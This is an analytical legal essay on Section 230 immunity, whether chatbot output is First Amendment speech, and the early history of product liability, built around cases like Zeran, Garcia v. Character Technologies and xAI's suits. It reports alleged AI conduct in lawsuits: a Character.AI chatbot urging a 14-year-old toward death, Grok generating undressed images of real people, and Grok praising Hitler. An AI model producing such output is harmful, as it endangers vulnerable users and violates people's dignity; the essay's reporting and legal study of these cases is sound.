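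Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove what the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) calls a "perverse incentive" not to moderate. The *Prodigy* ruling bound no other court, yet Congress overrode it less than nine months later.

The operative sentence forbids courts to treat an online service, or anyone who uses one, as "the publisher or speaker" of material that came from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A newspaper's website is therefore protected for its readers' comments but not for its own articles. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Kenneth Zeran based his case on the absence of the word "distributor" from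 the operative sentence.

### The Oklahoma City advertisements

In April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone used an AOL message board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, and gave Zeran's home number in Seattle for orders. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts. He ran a business from that number, so he could not easily give it up. He soon received abusive calls and death threats, at one point about every two minutes. According to the Internet Law Treatise's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, he complained to AOL repeatedly over four days, but new advertisements kept appearing. Nobody ever identified the person who posted them.

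Zeran sued AOL for taking too long to act. He argued that Section 230 protected AOL only from liability as a publisher, so it was still liable as a distributor once he had told it about the posts. The trial judge ruled for AOL based on the written claims alone. Three Fourth Circuit judges unanimously upheld the ruling in *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997).

Chief Judge Harvie Wilkinson's opinion made a legal argument and a practical one. The legal argument was that in defamation law, everyone who passes on a libel has "published" it. A distributor is therefore a kind of publisher with some extra protection, so a ban on treating AOL as a publisher also bars treating it as a distributor. Wilkinson reasoned that this holds even after the service receives a complaint, because deciding whether to leave the post up or take it down is a publisher's decision.

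The practical argument was that a service with millions of posts would have to investigate each complaint quickly, and would face liability for leaving a post up but not for removing it. Deleting the post would nearly always be cheaper, so anyone who disliked a post could get rid of it by complaining. Services that searched for harmful posts would also acquire the knowledge that made them liable, which was the problem Congress had set out to fix.

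The opinion went further than Zeran's complaint required. It described Section 230 as barring "any cause of action" that would make a service liable for third-party information, although the case was in substance about libel. Later courts relied heavily on that broader wording.

### From libel to product design

*Zeran* was the first federal appeals ruling on Section 230, as RCFP's *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content* (1997) noted, so courts elsewhere had little else to cite. AOL was a repeat player, and was also the defendant when the Tenth Circuit (2000), Florida's supreme court (2001) and the Third Circuit (2003) followed *Zeran*. In the Florida case, a mother lost her claim that AOL was negligent in letting a man use its chat rooms to sell images of her son's sexual abuse.

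In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that a social network should have done more to keep a 14-year-old girl away from the man who assaulted her. Matthew Herrick later brought a product liability claim against the dating app Grindr, after his former boyfriend used fake profiles of him to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it had no effective way to block such profiles. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred this claim too, because the harm came from what another user had posted.

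The Seventh Circuit questioned *Zeran*'s broad reading of the immunity in 2003. California's supreme court adopted that reading in 2006 while admitting that the consequences were troubling, and left any change to Congress, much as the US Supreme Court later did with patent royalties in *Kimble*. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a flat-sharing site was not immune for requiring users to answer questions about sex and sexual orientation, because it had helped to develop the resulting profiles. The court also warned that websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" unless close cases were decided in their favor.

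The cost of litigation matters as much to a small website as the risk of losing. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that early dismissal is Section 230's main benefit, because a site that faces a long lawsuit over a user's post will usually delete the post. A review site can publish millions of reviews without checking any of them if it can get most suits dismissed at the start. EFF's *Section 230* (2025), a one-page summary by a digital rights group, lists email, Yelp, Etsy and Reddit among the services that the law protects. Whole industries had grown up without notice liability by the time anyone seriously proposed returning to it.

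### Did the court get the statute right?

Justice Clarence Thomas made the best-known case against *Zeran* in 2020, in a statement accompanying the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma Software*. He pointed out that *Prodigy*, the ruling Congress meant to override, had depended on the difference between publishers and distributors, yet Congress used only the word "publisher" in Section 230. He added that the same act made it a crime to knowingly display certain material to children, so Congress knew how to make liability depend on knowledge. Thomas also objected that courts had extended Section 230 to claims about defective products. He did not say how he would decide a particular case, and such statements are not binding.

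Wyden and Cox have defended the broad reading. Techdirt reports that both have endorsed the duck-bites passage, and in 2023 they urged the Supreme Court to hold that the section covers automated recommendations. Jeff Kosseff, author of a history of the section, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), also thinks *Zeran* carried out what Wyden and Cox intended. Statements by two sponsors years later are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole meant. A 2002 House committee report is somewhat better evidence. It listed *Zeran* and the Florida case among rulings that had interpreted the section correctly, though it came from a later Congress.

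Thomas's argument about distributors seems stronger on the wording alone, but only slightly, because lawyers did use "publication" to cover both roles. The practical argument is easier to test because notice liability exists elsewhere. Section 230 does not affect copyright law, and since 1998 hosts have generally had to remove infringing material promptly after a complaint to keep their protection from damages. YouTube grew under that rule, and European Union law has applied a similar one to illegal content in general since 2000, so large hosting businesses can survive notice liability. That doesn't answer Wilkinson's worry about deletion, which is more serious for libel than for copyright because a host usually cannot find out whether an accusation is true.

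### One amendment and one missed chance

Congress has narrowed the section once. In 2016 the First Circuit held that the section protected Backpage, a classified advertising site, from a lawsuit by three women who said traffickers had sold them through its advertisements when they were minors. Two years later Congress passed FOSTA by 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. FOSTA removed the section's protection against certain federal civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking.

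Within days of the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in the United States, citing the new law. The history of corporate personhood lacks this kind of evidence of causation, in which a company changes its behaviour as soon as the rule changes. The closure also gives some support to Wilkinson's prediction, since Craigslist removed lawful advertisements along with any unlawful ones.

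The Supreme Court had a chance to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Islamic State gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a student, in Paris in 2015. Her family argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos and that a recommendation was Google's own act. Justice Elena Kagan said at the hearing that she and her colleagues were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet". The Court decided in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that similar facts did not amount to aiding terrorism. It then sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court in a three-page opinion without interpreting the statute.

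### Narrowing from below

Lower courts had already begun to distinguish *Zeran*. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that printed the user's speed on a photo. The parents of two of the men said many users believed the app rewarded speeds above 100. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let those parents sue over the filter's design. Snap could have met its duty to make a reasonably safe product by removing the filter, without reviewing users' posts.

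The Ninth Circuit now looks at the legal duty behind each claim. If the only way to meet the duty is to monitor what users post, Section 230 bars the claim. This test leaves *Zeran*'s result intact, but many claims about a platform's design fall outside the immunity. It also gives an advantage to lawyers who can describe the same injury as the result of a product defect.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) was a more direct challenge. TikTok's recommendation system showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and she died trying it. The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court ruling from a few weeks earlier, to reason that a platform engages in its own expression when it arranges other people's posts. On that reasoning, a recommendation is TikTok's speech and not information from "another" provider.

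*Moody* was about free speech and, as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) points out, did not address Section 230, so *Anderson* shows how quickly precedent can drift. *Anderson*'s reasoning is also open to doubt, because a newspaper editor who chooses which letters to print both expresses a judgment and publishes other people's words, and *Zeran* protected that sort of choice. The Second Circuit had held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that Section 230 covered recommendations, and the Fourth Circuit kept to the broad view of immunity in 2025.

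Pressure on Section 230 increased in 2026. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts issued a ruling against Meta that "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" Section 230 in the state, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026). A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google responsible for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that third-party content, not the platforms themselves, had addicted her (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

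In August the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and gives no right to avoid a trial. Meta had wanted to appeal immediately after a judge refused to dismiss claims that its apps addict children. It cited earlier opinions in which the Ninth Circuit had called the section an immunity "from suit". The panel replied that the court had never considered this question in those opinions, and that courts are not bound by "matters that are simply assumed". Unlike the Supreme Court in *Beckwith*, the panel checked what the earlier cases had settled.

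Techdirt notes that more than 3,000 lawsuits can now go ahead and calls the ruling a huge deal. Trial judges can still dismiss weak claims early, but when a judge refuses, companies mostly can no longer appeal immediately. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in another 2026 case, a federal judge in California used Section 230 to dismiss claims over fraudulent apps in Google's store, though the plaintiffs could revise their complaint.

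### Text that a model generates

Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer depends on how the statute defines a content provider. If the company behind the chatbot is responsible even "in part" for creating the answer, the answer is not information from somebody else. Cox takes this view, and Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* quotes him as saying that when ChatGPT creates illegal content, "Section 230 will not be a defense". People who defend *Zeran* by citing what the statute's authors intended therefore have some difficulty extending it to chatbots.

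Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion at the *Gonzalez* hearing. The statute's definitions include software that helps to "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" content. Gorsuch said that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond that and would not be protected, but he was assuming this to set up a different question. Like Waite's remark in 1886, his comment from the bench had no legal force.

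The argument for coverage is that a model recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers that human speech also rearranges existing words, and that the argument should fail where the chatbot created the falsehood. The argument is more plausible where a chatbot accurately summarises a libellous web page, much as a search engine shows an extract. Even then, courts may be unsympathetic. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, describes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was a content provider for dossiers it sold about people, although not all of the material was its own.

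Some users work hard to get around a model's safeguards, and Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the user as co-creators. Section 230's definition of a content provider allows for more than one, but a company that is one of them has no protection for its own part in creating the content.

AI companies have been slow to test this immunity in court. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, relied on the First Amendment when it moved to dismiss a suit over a teenager's death. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on ordinary principles of fault and damages.

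1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* describes a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI pleaded Section 230 in its answer, but listing a defence takes little effort and does not show that the company expects to win on it. The parents also claim defective design and failure to warn, so a court could reject the defence under *Lemmon* without deciding who created the text.

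The most relevant rulings so far concern advertising tools. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over fraudulent advertisements that used his face. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative tools had helped to make the unlawful advertisements. Federal judges in California let both cases continue because whether Meta had contributed enough to lose its Section 230 protection was a question of fact. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that *Bouck* was decided on a motion to dismiss, binds no other court and may never reach a higher court. *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense* (Smith, Mottahed and Fisher, 2026) points out that the judge in *Bouck* reached a different conclusion about Section 230 on the same day in *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerns fake investment advertisements. Meta invoked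 Section 230 again in *Suddeth* in August.

Companies have a stronger claim to immunity when they use AI only to sort or remove what people post. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a court held that Section 230 protected X's use of AI to moderate accounts. Another judge found that a California law requiring platforms to take down election deepfakes conflicted with Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Section 230 can therefore protect a platform that hosts a fake video, though the platform might be liable if its own software had made the video.

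Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, both generates images and publishes them. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* explains that users could tag Grok under someone's photo on X and ask it to alter the picture, and the result would appear publicly as a reply. People whose photos Grok altered to show them undressed are suing in California. Users supplied the photo and the request, but Grok made the new image, so it is hard to describe xAI as only a host.

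In August 2026 Crowell & Moring still described whether Section 230 protects features that use generative AI to transform or summarise content as a question of first impression, one the courts had yet to settle. Congress could settle the question before the courts do. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to exclude claims about generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a full vote. A broader draft from Senator Mark Warner's office would remove protection for speech that a service created or funded, even in part. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that three other AI bills were before Congress in September 2026, on a kill switch, a ban on superintelligence, and safety, and that none had a date for a vote.

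## Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

An AI company that cannot rely on Section 230 can still raise a First Amendment defence, which Congress cannot repeal. The First Amendment stops federal and state governments from restricting speech, with a few exceptions such as defamation and incitement to violence. It also limits private lawsuits, because a court that makes someone pay damages for their words is using government power. If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, many laws and lawsuits about those answers will fail.

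### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted to the app and fell in love with the character. She described the relationship as emotionally and sexually abusive (Associated Press, 2025). In Setzer's last exchange with the chatbot, the character urged him to come home to her, and he killed himself moments later. Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, and Google, whose engineers had first built the underlying model.

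The company asked the court to dismiss the case. It cited earlier lawsuits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, as Courthouse News reported. People have a First Amendment right to receive speech, and the company's other main argument was that a win for Garcia would take the chatbots' words away from everyone else who used the app. Its lawyers told the court that this right covers speech "regardless of its source", according to the National Constitution Center. They also quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's line in *Citizens United* that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers".

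Character AI relied on its customers' rights as listeners rather than on its own speech rights. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that it did so to avoid saying whether it publishes what its chatbots write. It could then still deny being the publisher if someone sued it for defamation.

Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the company's motion on 21 May 2025. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but those rights would help only if the output of its large language model (LLM), the software that generates a chatbot's text, was speech. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), but she thought they had not explained the comparison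 well enough.

In a footnote, Conway added that a chatbot is not a "person" and that the Bill of Rights therefore does not protect it. The wording closely follows a 1983 appeals ruling about Blackie, a cat whose owners had him talk for money on the streets of Augusta, Georgia. Goldman calls the footnote a straw man because nobody had claimed that the chatbot had rights.

### What the order settled

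Conway decided only that this company, in these briefs, had not yet shown that its chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". As a trial judge's ruling, the order bound no other court. Conway could also revisit the question herself, and Goldman expected the company's lawyers to take "at this stage" as an invitation to try again once both sides had gathered evidence.

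Some descriptions of the order went much further. Courthouse News reported Conway as saying that large language models "are not speech". The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring Garcia's case, said the outputs "are not protected speech". Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately called this part of the ruling a "punt". The headnote in *Santa Clara* similarly overstated a ruling, although Conway's actual words are much easier to look up than Chief Justice Waite's were.

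Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. A defendant normally has to wait until a case ends, but a federal judge can allow an earlier appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if the answer might speed up the case. The free speech group FIRE supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) with an argument about path dependence. Its main example was *Zeran*, which it described as a single early ruling that put the law on "a seemingly permanent path". FIRE approves of where that path led, but argued that a higher court should check Conway's reasoning before other judges adopted it.

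Conway found outside briefs unhelpful on this question and refused to accept them, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). A week later she also denied an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports her view that the lawsuit would continue even if the appeals court reversed her. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the order.

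The order has since influenced the debate over AI speech mainly through briefs and commentary. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, contrasts it with a Georgia state ruling that suggested a chatbot's output could be expressive. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026), a lawyer's essay defending AI speech, opens by attacking the order's "words strung together" line. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that courts had still given no definitive guidance. An appeals court that takes up the question need not follow Conway's order, but it will probably have to discuss it.

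### Suits still open in late 2026

The next important ruling may come from a lawsuit brought by an AI company. A company that sues to block a statute chooses which law to challenge and when, and does not have to argue against a grieving parent. xAI has brought two such suits in 2026.

In the spring, xAI challenged Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. It told the court that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is an expressive act and that Grok's outputs are protected speech, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and a judge halted the law in the same week (Frieth, *Judge Halts Colorado AI Law After First Amendment Challenge*), though such an order is provisional.

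xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law is a less sympathetic case. The law bans AI tools that "nudify" people by adding realistic intimate body parts to a picture that did not show them. State lawmakers passed it by 197 votes to 1, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The company argues that the ban restricts speech because of its content and that the definition of an "intimate part" covers body parts people routinely show in public (Fortune, 2026). Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks people should shun both the apps and those who use them, but he agrees that the law is far too broad.

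On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He did not decide the First Amendment question, reasoning that a company in real fear of irreparable harm would have sued sooner. xAI appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On 2 October, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). That court's rulings bind federal trial judges in seven states, so an opinion from it on the First Amendment question would carry far more weight than Conway's order.

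In May 2026 Quartz reported that one of Anthropic's lawsuits in its dispute with the Pentagon alleges *compelled speech*, on the theory that the government may not force a company to build tools it finds unconscionable. The First Amendment generally bars the government from making people express messages they reject. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to make wedding sites for same-sex couples. A court could accept Anthropic's claim without deciding whether any particular chatbot answer is speech, but it would have to decide whether building a model is more like designing a website or manufacturing equipment. If it found that training a model is expression, other developers could use the ruling to challenge laws that require safety training.

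OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, pleading that their claims would restrain protected speech. In another case, a woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit because it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her claims, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the judge dismisses the case because OpenAI owed no duty, the ruling will leave open whether ChatGPT's output is protected speech.

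### Four routes to protection

No company in these cases claims that a chatbot has rights, so each has to identify people or a corporation whose rights a restriction would infringe.

One possible speaker is the developer. FIRE argues that developers express themselves when they select training material and reward a model for some answers over others. In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a federal judge in Illinois used similar reasoning to dismiss claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The judge held that the First Amendment applied because humans had written algorithms that produced words and images "its human creators intended". Intention is harder to show for an LLM. Character Technologies intended its chatbot to sound like Daenerys, but nobody there chose the sentences it wrote to Setzer or knew about them. The argument is stronger for choices that affect every answer,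 such as a model's tone or its refusal to take sides in elections. But a company that calls an answer its own expression can hardly claim Section 230 protection for it.

An argument based on listeners' rights avoids the question of intention. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans notify the post office if they wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the readers' rights and did not ask whether the foreign senders had any. Barthold draws on *Lamont* to argue that "attacks on AI speech are attacks on *you*". But people had written that propaganda, so the Court did not have to decide whether text without a human author is speech, the question Conway left open.

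The Supreme Court has also given listeners weaker protection than speakers. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to let in. The Court agreed that the case involved their right to hear him, but ruled against them because the government had given a legitimate reason for keeping him out. Users have a better claim when they adopt a chatbot's words as their own. A campaigner who hands out a leaflet drafted by a chatbot is clearly engaging in speech, but this argument does little to protect a chatbot's output in a private conversation like Setzer's.

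Companies can also rely on a right to editorial choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited the ability of large social media platforms to remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts under its own content standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It also did not decide whether this reasoning applies to feeds that respond only to what users do online.

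Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a further doubt in a separate opinion that no other justice joined. If a company's staff write an algorithm to remove posts they consider hateful, she wrote, the algorithm carries out their choice, but if they ask an AI tool to decide what is hateful, the First Amendment answer "might" be different. Conway found this "instructive" in *Garcia*. FIRE objects that Barrett was speculating about facts not before the Court and reached no conclusion.

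In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law on addictive feeds for minors. Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026) reports that the judge described a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. A court could also see a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear as a mirror of their interests.

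*Moody* concerned platforms' arrangement of other people's words, while Garcia's case concerned new words produced by a chatbot. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, criticises Conway on this ground in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The same distinction makes it harder for AI companies to rely on Kagan's opinion in *Moody*. That opinion fits best when a model refuses a request, because a company that writes a policy on what its model will not discuss, and trains the model to follow it, resembles a platform with content rules. A law that requires a model to answer would therefore be more vulnerable under *Moody* than a law that prevents it from answering, and most safety rules are of the second kind.

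Finally, a company can point to its own rights as a corporation. *Bellotti* and *Citizens United* establish that corporations have free speech rights, but not that everything a corporation makes is speech. A car company has the same First Amendment rights as a newspaper company, but its brakes are not expression. The corporation's rights therefore matter only if one of the other arguments shows that the output or the choices behind it count as expression.

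### The dispute among scholars

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made the best-known early case for protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They accept that AI programs have no rights. They think the developers' rights may be enough to protect the output, but they put more weight on users' rights to listen and to speak with the help of AI.

Calvert relies on *Brown*, in which the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters and dialogue. A role-playing chatbot does that too. California argued that games were different because players influence the plot, but Scalia answered that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been doing so since 1969. The comparison works well for a chatbot that plays a fantasy queen, but it is weaker for the words the chatbot produces, because human writers composed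 the dialogue and possible endings of those games and books.

Barthold is more concerned with what governments would do if they were free to regulate output. He notes that 60% of Americans already use AI to find information and warns that officials could ban model output on subjects such as immigration enforcement or the horrors of slavery. FIRE asks whether a government could make AI systems leave out the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War. These worries are serious, and anyone who wants a ruling that output is not speech needs to answer them.

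In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that even when a government may ban a type of speech, it may not ban only the examples whose viewpoint it dislikes. Courts could apply a similar rule to chatbots and strike down political censorship without giving every answer full protection. But *R.A.V.* concerned speech, so a court that had held that the First Amendment does not cover AI output at all would have to explain why the rule still applied.

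The main argument against protection is that nobody means what a chatbot writes. The law professor Peter Salib argues, in Quartz's summary, that when a model produces text "no one thereby expresses themselves". He adds that rules to reduce the risks of AI will, for technical reasons, have to limit what models can "say", so full protection would seriously threaten those rules. A brief in *Garcia* from TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a similar argument about intent and compared the issue to copyright, which does not protect works without a human author. The comparison is weak because the First Amendment protects people who print facts or Shakespeare's plays, which copyright does not cover either.

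The argument from intent is stronger, and it does not depend on how capable the models are. Columbia Journalism Review bases its version on a 2021 paper that described language models as stitching words together "without any reference to meaning". That description may be wrong about current models, but even if a model understood every word, it would still be unclear whether any person had expressed anything. Listeners' rights are the best reply to Salib, so much of the disagreement is about whether people can have a right to receive speech when nobody is speaking.

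Schneier accuses AI companies of claiming a chatbot's output as human speech when they want constitutional rights, but blaming the machine or the user when the output causes harm. OpenAI invoked the First Amendment against the Raines in the same filing in which it argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is" and that Adam had got round its safeguards. xAI tells a court that Grok's outputs are protected speech, but when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update independent of the model. Google told a Munich court in May 2026 that nobody should trust its AI summaries without checking them.

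Some of this is ordinary legal practice. Defendants may plead inconsistent arguments, and a warning that a text may contain errors doesn't stop it from being speech. But Goldman's explanation of the strategy in *Garcia* still supports Schneier, because arguing from users' rights lets a company seek protection for the words without claiming them as its own. Courts have a partial remedy in judicial estoppel, which can stop a party that has won on one position from later taking the opposite one. If xAI wins in Colorado because Grok's answers are xAI's own expression, people who say Grok has defamed them will quote the ruling against the company.

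Schneier also mentions a Massachusetts woman convicted of manslaughter for urging her boyfriend, by text and phone, to kill himself. He uses the case to show that human speakers are held responsible for what they say. It also shows that words can be punished and still count as speech, so Garcia might have won even if Conway had ruled that the chatbot's output was speech.

FIRE makes a related argument from defamation law. Defamation requires a false statement, so FIRE reasons that a chatbot's output cannot defame anyone if it is not speech. Judges have let defamation suits over chatbot output proceed. In July 2026, one ordered Google to defend a suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). But FIRE's argument is incomplete, because a court could find that a company published a false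 statement, as defamation law uses those terms, without deciding that the Constitution protects a chatbot's true statements.

### One safety rule under three standards

Suppose a state passes this rule after a case like Setzer's: "No company may let a chatbot encourage a user under 18 to attempt suicide, or give such a user instructions for doing so." A company sues to block it. The court must first decide how closely to examine the rule, which depends largely on whether the chatbot's output is speech.

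| | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny | Ordinary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it would apply | the output is fully protected speech | the rule regulates design and affects speech only incidentally | the output is not speech |
| Who has to make the case | the state | the state | the company |
| Purpose required | compelling | important, and unrelated to suppressing ideas | any legitimate purpose |
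| Evidence required | proof of a real problem that the speech causes | substantial evidence, with some deference to lawmakers | none, if lawmakers could rationally have believed it |
| How well the rule must fit | no less restrictive rule would work as well | the rule may not restrict much more speech than necessary | a rational connection is enough |
| Likely result | uncertain | the rule probably survives | the rule survives |

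Strict scrutiny would apply because the rule depends on what the chatbot's words mean. Protecting children's lives is a compelling purpose, so the dispute would be about the state's evidence and how narrowly the rule is drawn. The test can be demanding. In *Brown*, California defended its ban on selling violent video games to minors with studies that found a correlation between such games and aggression, but the Supreme Court wanted proof that the games caused harm. The state in this example could cite Setzer's death, but the case settled, so no jury decided what caused it.

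The company would then argue that the rule covers too little, because it leaves out songs and websites that carry the same message, and too much, because it might stop a chatbot from playing Juliet for a school class. It would also argue that parental controls or automatic referrals to a crisis line might work as well while restricting less speech. The state could answer that a chatbot, unlike a song, can reply to a lonely teenager late at night.

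A Minnesota case suggests that a court might uphold only part of the example rule. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. In 2014 the state's supreme court applied strict scrutiny to the law he was charged under. It struck down the ban on *encouraging* or *advising* suicide as too broad but upheld the ban on *assisting* it, which can include giving someone instructions. By that reasoning, the part of the example rule about instructions has a good chance of being upheld. The part about encouragement is more likely to be struck down, although a court might allow it because the rule protects only minors.

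Under intermediate scrutiny the state would need a proper record of the danger, but it would not have to show that every less restrictive alternative would fail. The Supreme Court used this standard in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) to uphold a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. Under ordinary review the state in the example would need no record, and the company would have to rule out every rational reason for the law.

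The same classification would affect many other rules. In the Minnesota case, xAI does not dispute the state's interest in curbing nudified images (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). If the images are speech, the argument will be about how precisely the legislature drafted the ban, which will matter much less if they are not. Colorado's discrimination law and a rule against giving out instructions for biological weapons would also first raise the question of whether the output is speech.

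Rules to prevent disasters that have not yet happened could be especially hard to defend under strict scrutiny. A state that bans chatbots from explaining how to make a pathogen more contagious cannot show that a chatbot's explanation has ever caused an epidemic, and waiting for that evidence would defeat the ban's purpose. The state could find some support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, and deferred to the government's prediction that such advice would help them. But that case involved foreign affairs and national security, and courts might defer less to a state legislature.

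A court can also decide a case without classifying the output. When TikTok challenged the law that required its Chinese owner to sell it, the Supreme Court assumed in January 2025 that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law. It also urged caution in cases about new technologies. A judge who thought the example rule would survive any of the three standards could do the same. That would leave the status of chatbot output for another case, as long as later courts did not treat the assumption as a decision.

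## Whether a chatbot is a product

Garcia's lawsuit was partly about speech, but her main claim was that Character.AI was a defective product. Many people who have since sued AI companies over a death or mental breakdown make the same claim about other chatbots. *Product liability* is the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective goods. In the United States, state judges made most of this law, and they broadened it by expanding one narrow exception until it replaced the original rule.

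### From a mail coach to a Buick

In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English mail coach broke down and lamed its driver. Wright had promised the Postmaster General, but not the driver, that he would keep the coach in repair, so the court rejected the driver's claim. Lord Abinger warned of "absurd and outrageous consequences" if people outside a contract could sue over it. Although the driver had based his claim on Wright's broken promise, later judges cited the case for a wider rule that a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to its own customer.

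New York's highest court made an exception in *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852). A drug manufacturer had sold a jar of belladonna, a poison, labelled as dandelion. The jar passed through two druggists before Mary Thomas took some and fell dangerously ill. She won because a mislabelled poison put human life in "imminent danger". The court said a carriage builder would not have been liable to a stranger in the same way.

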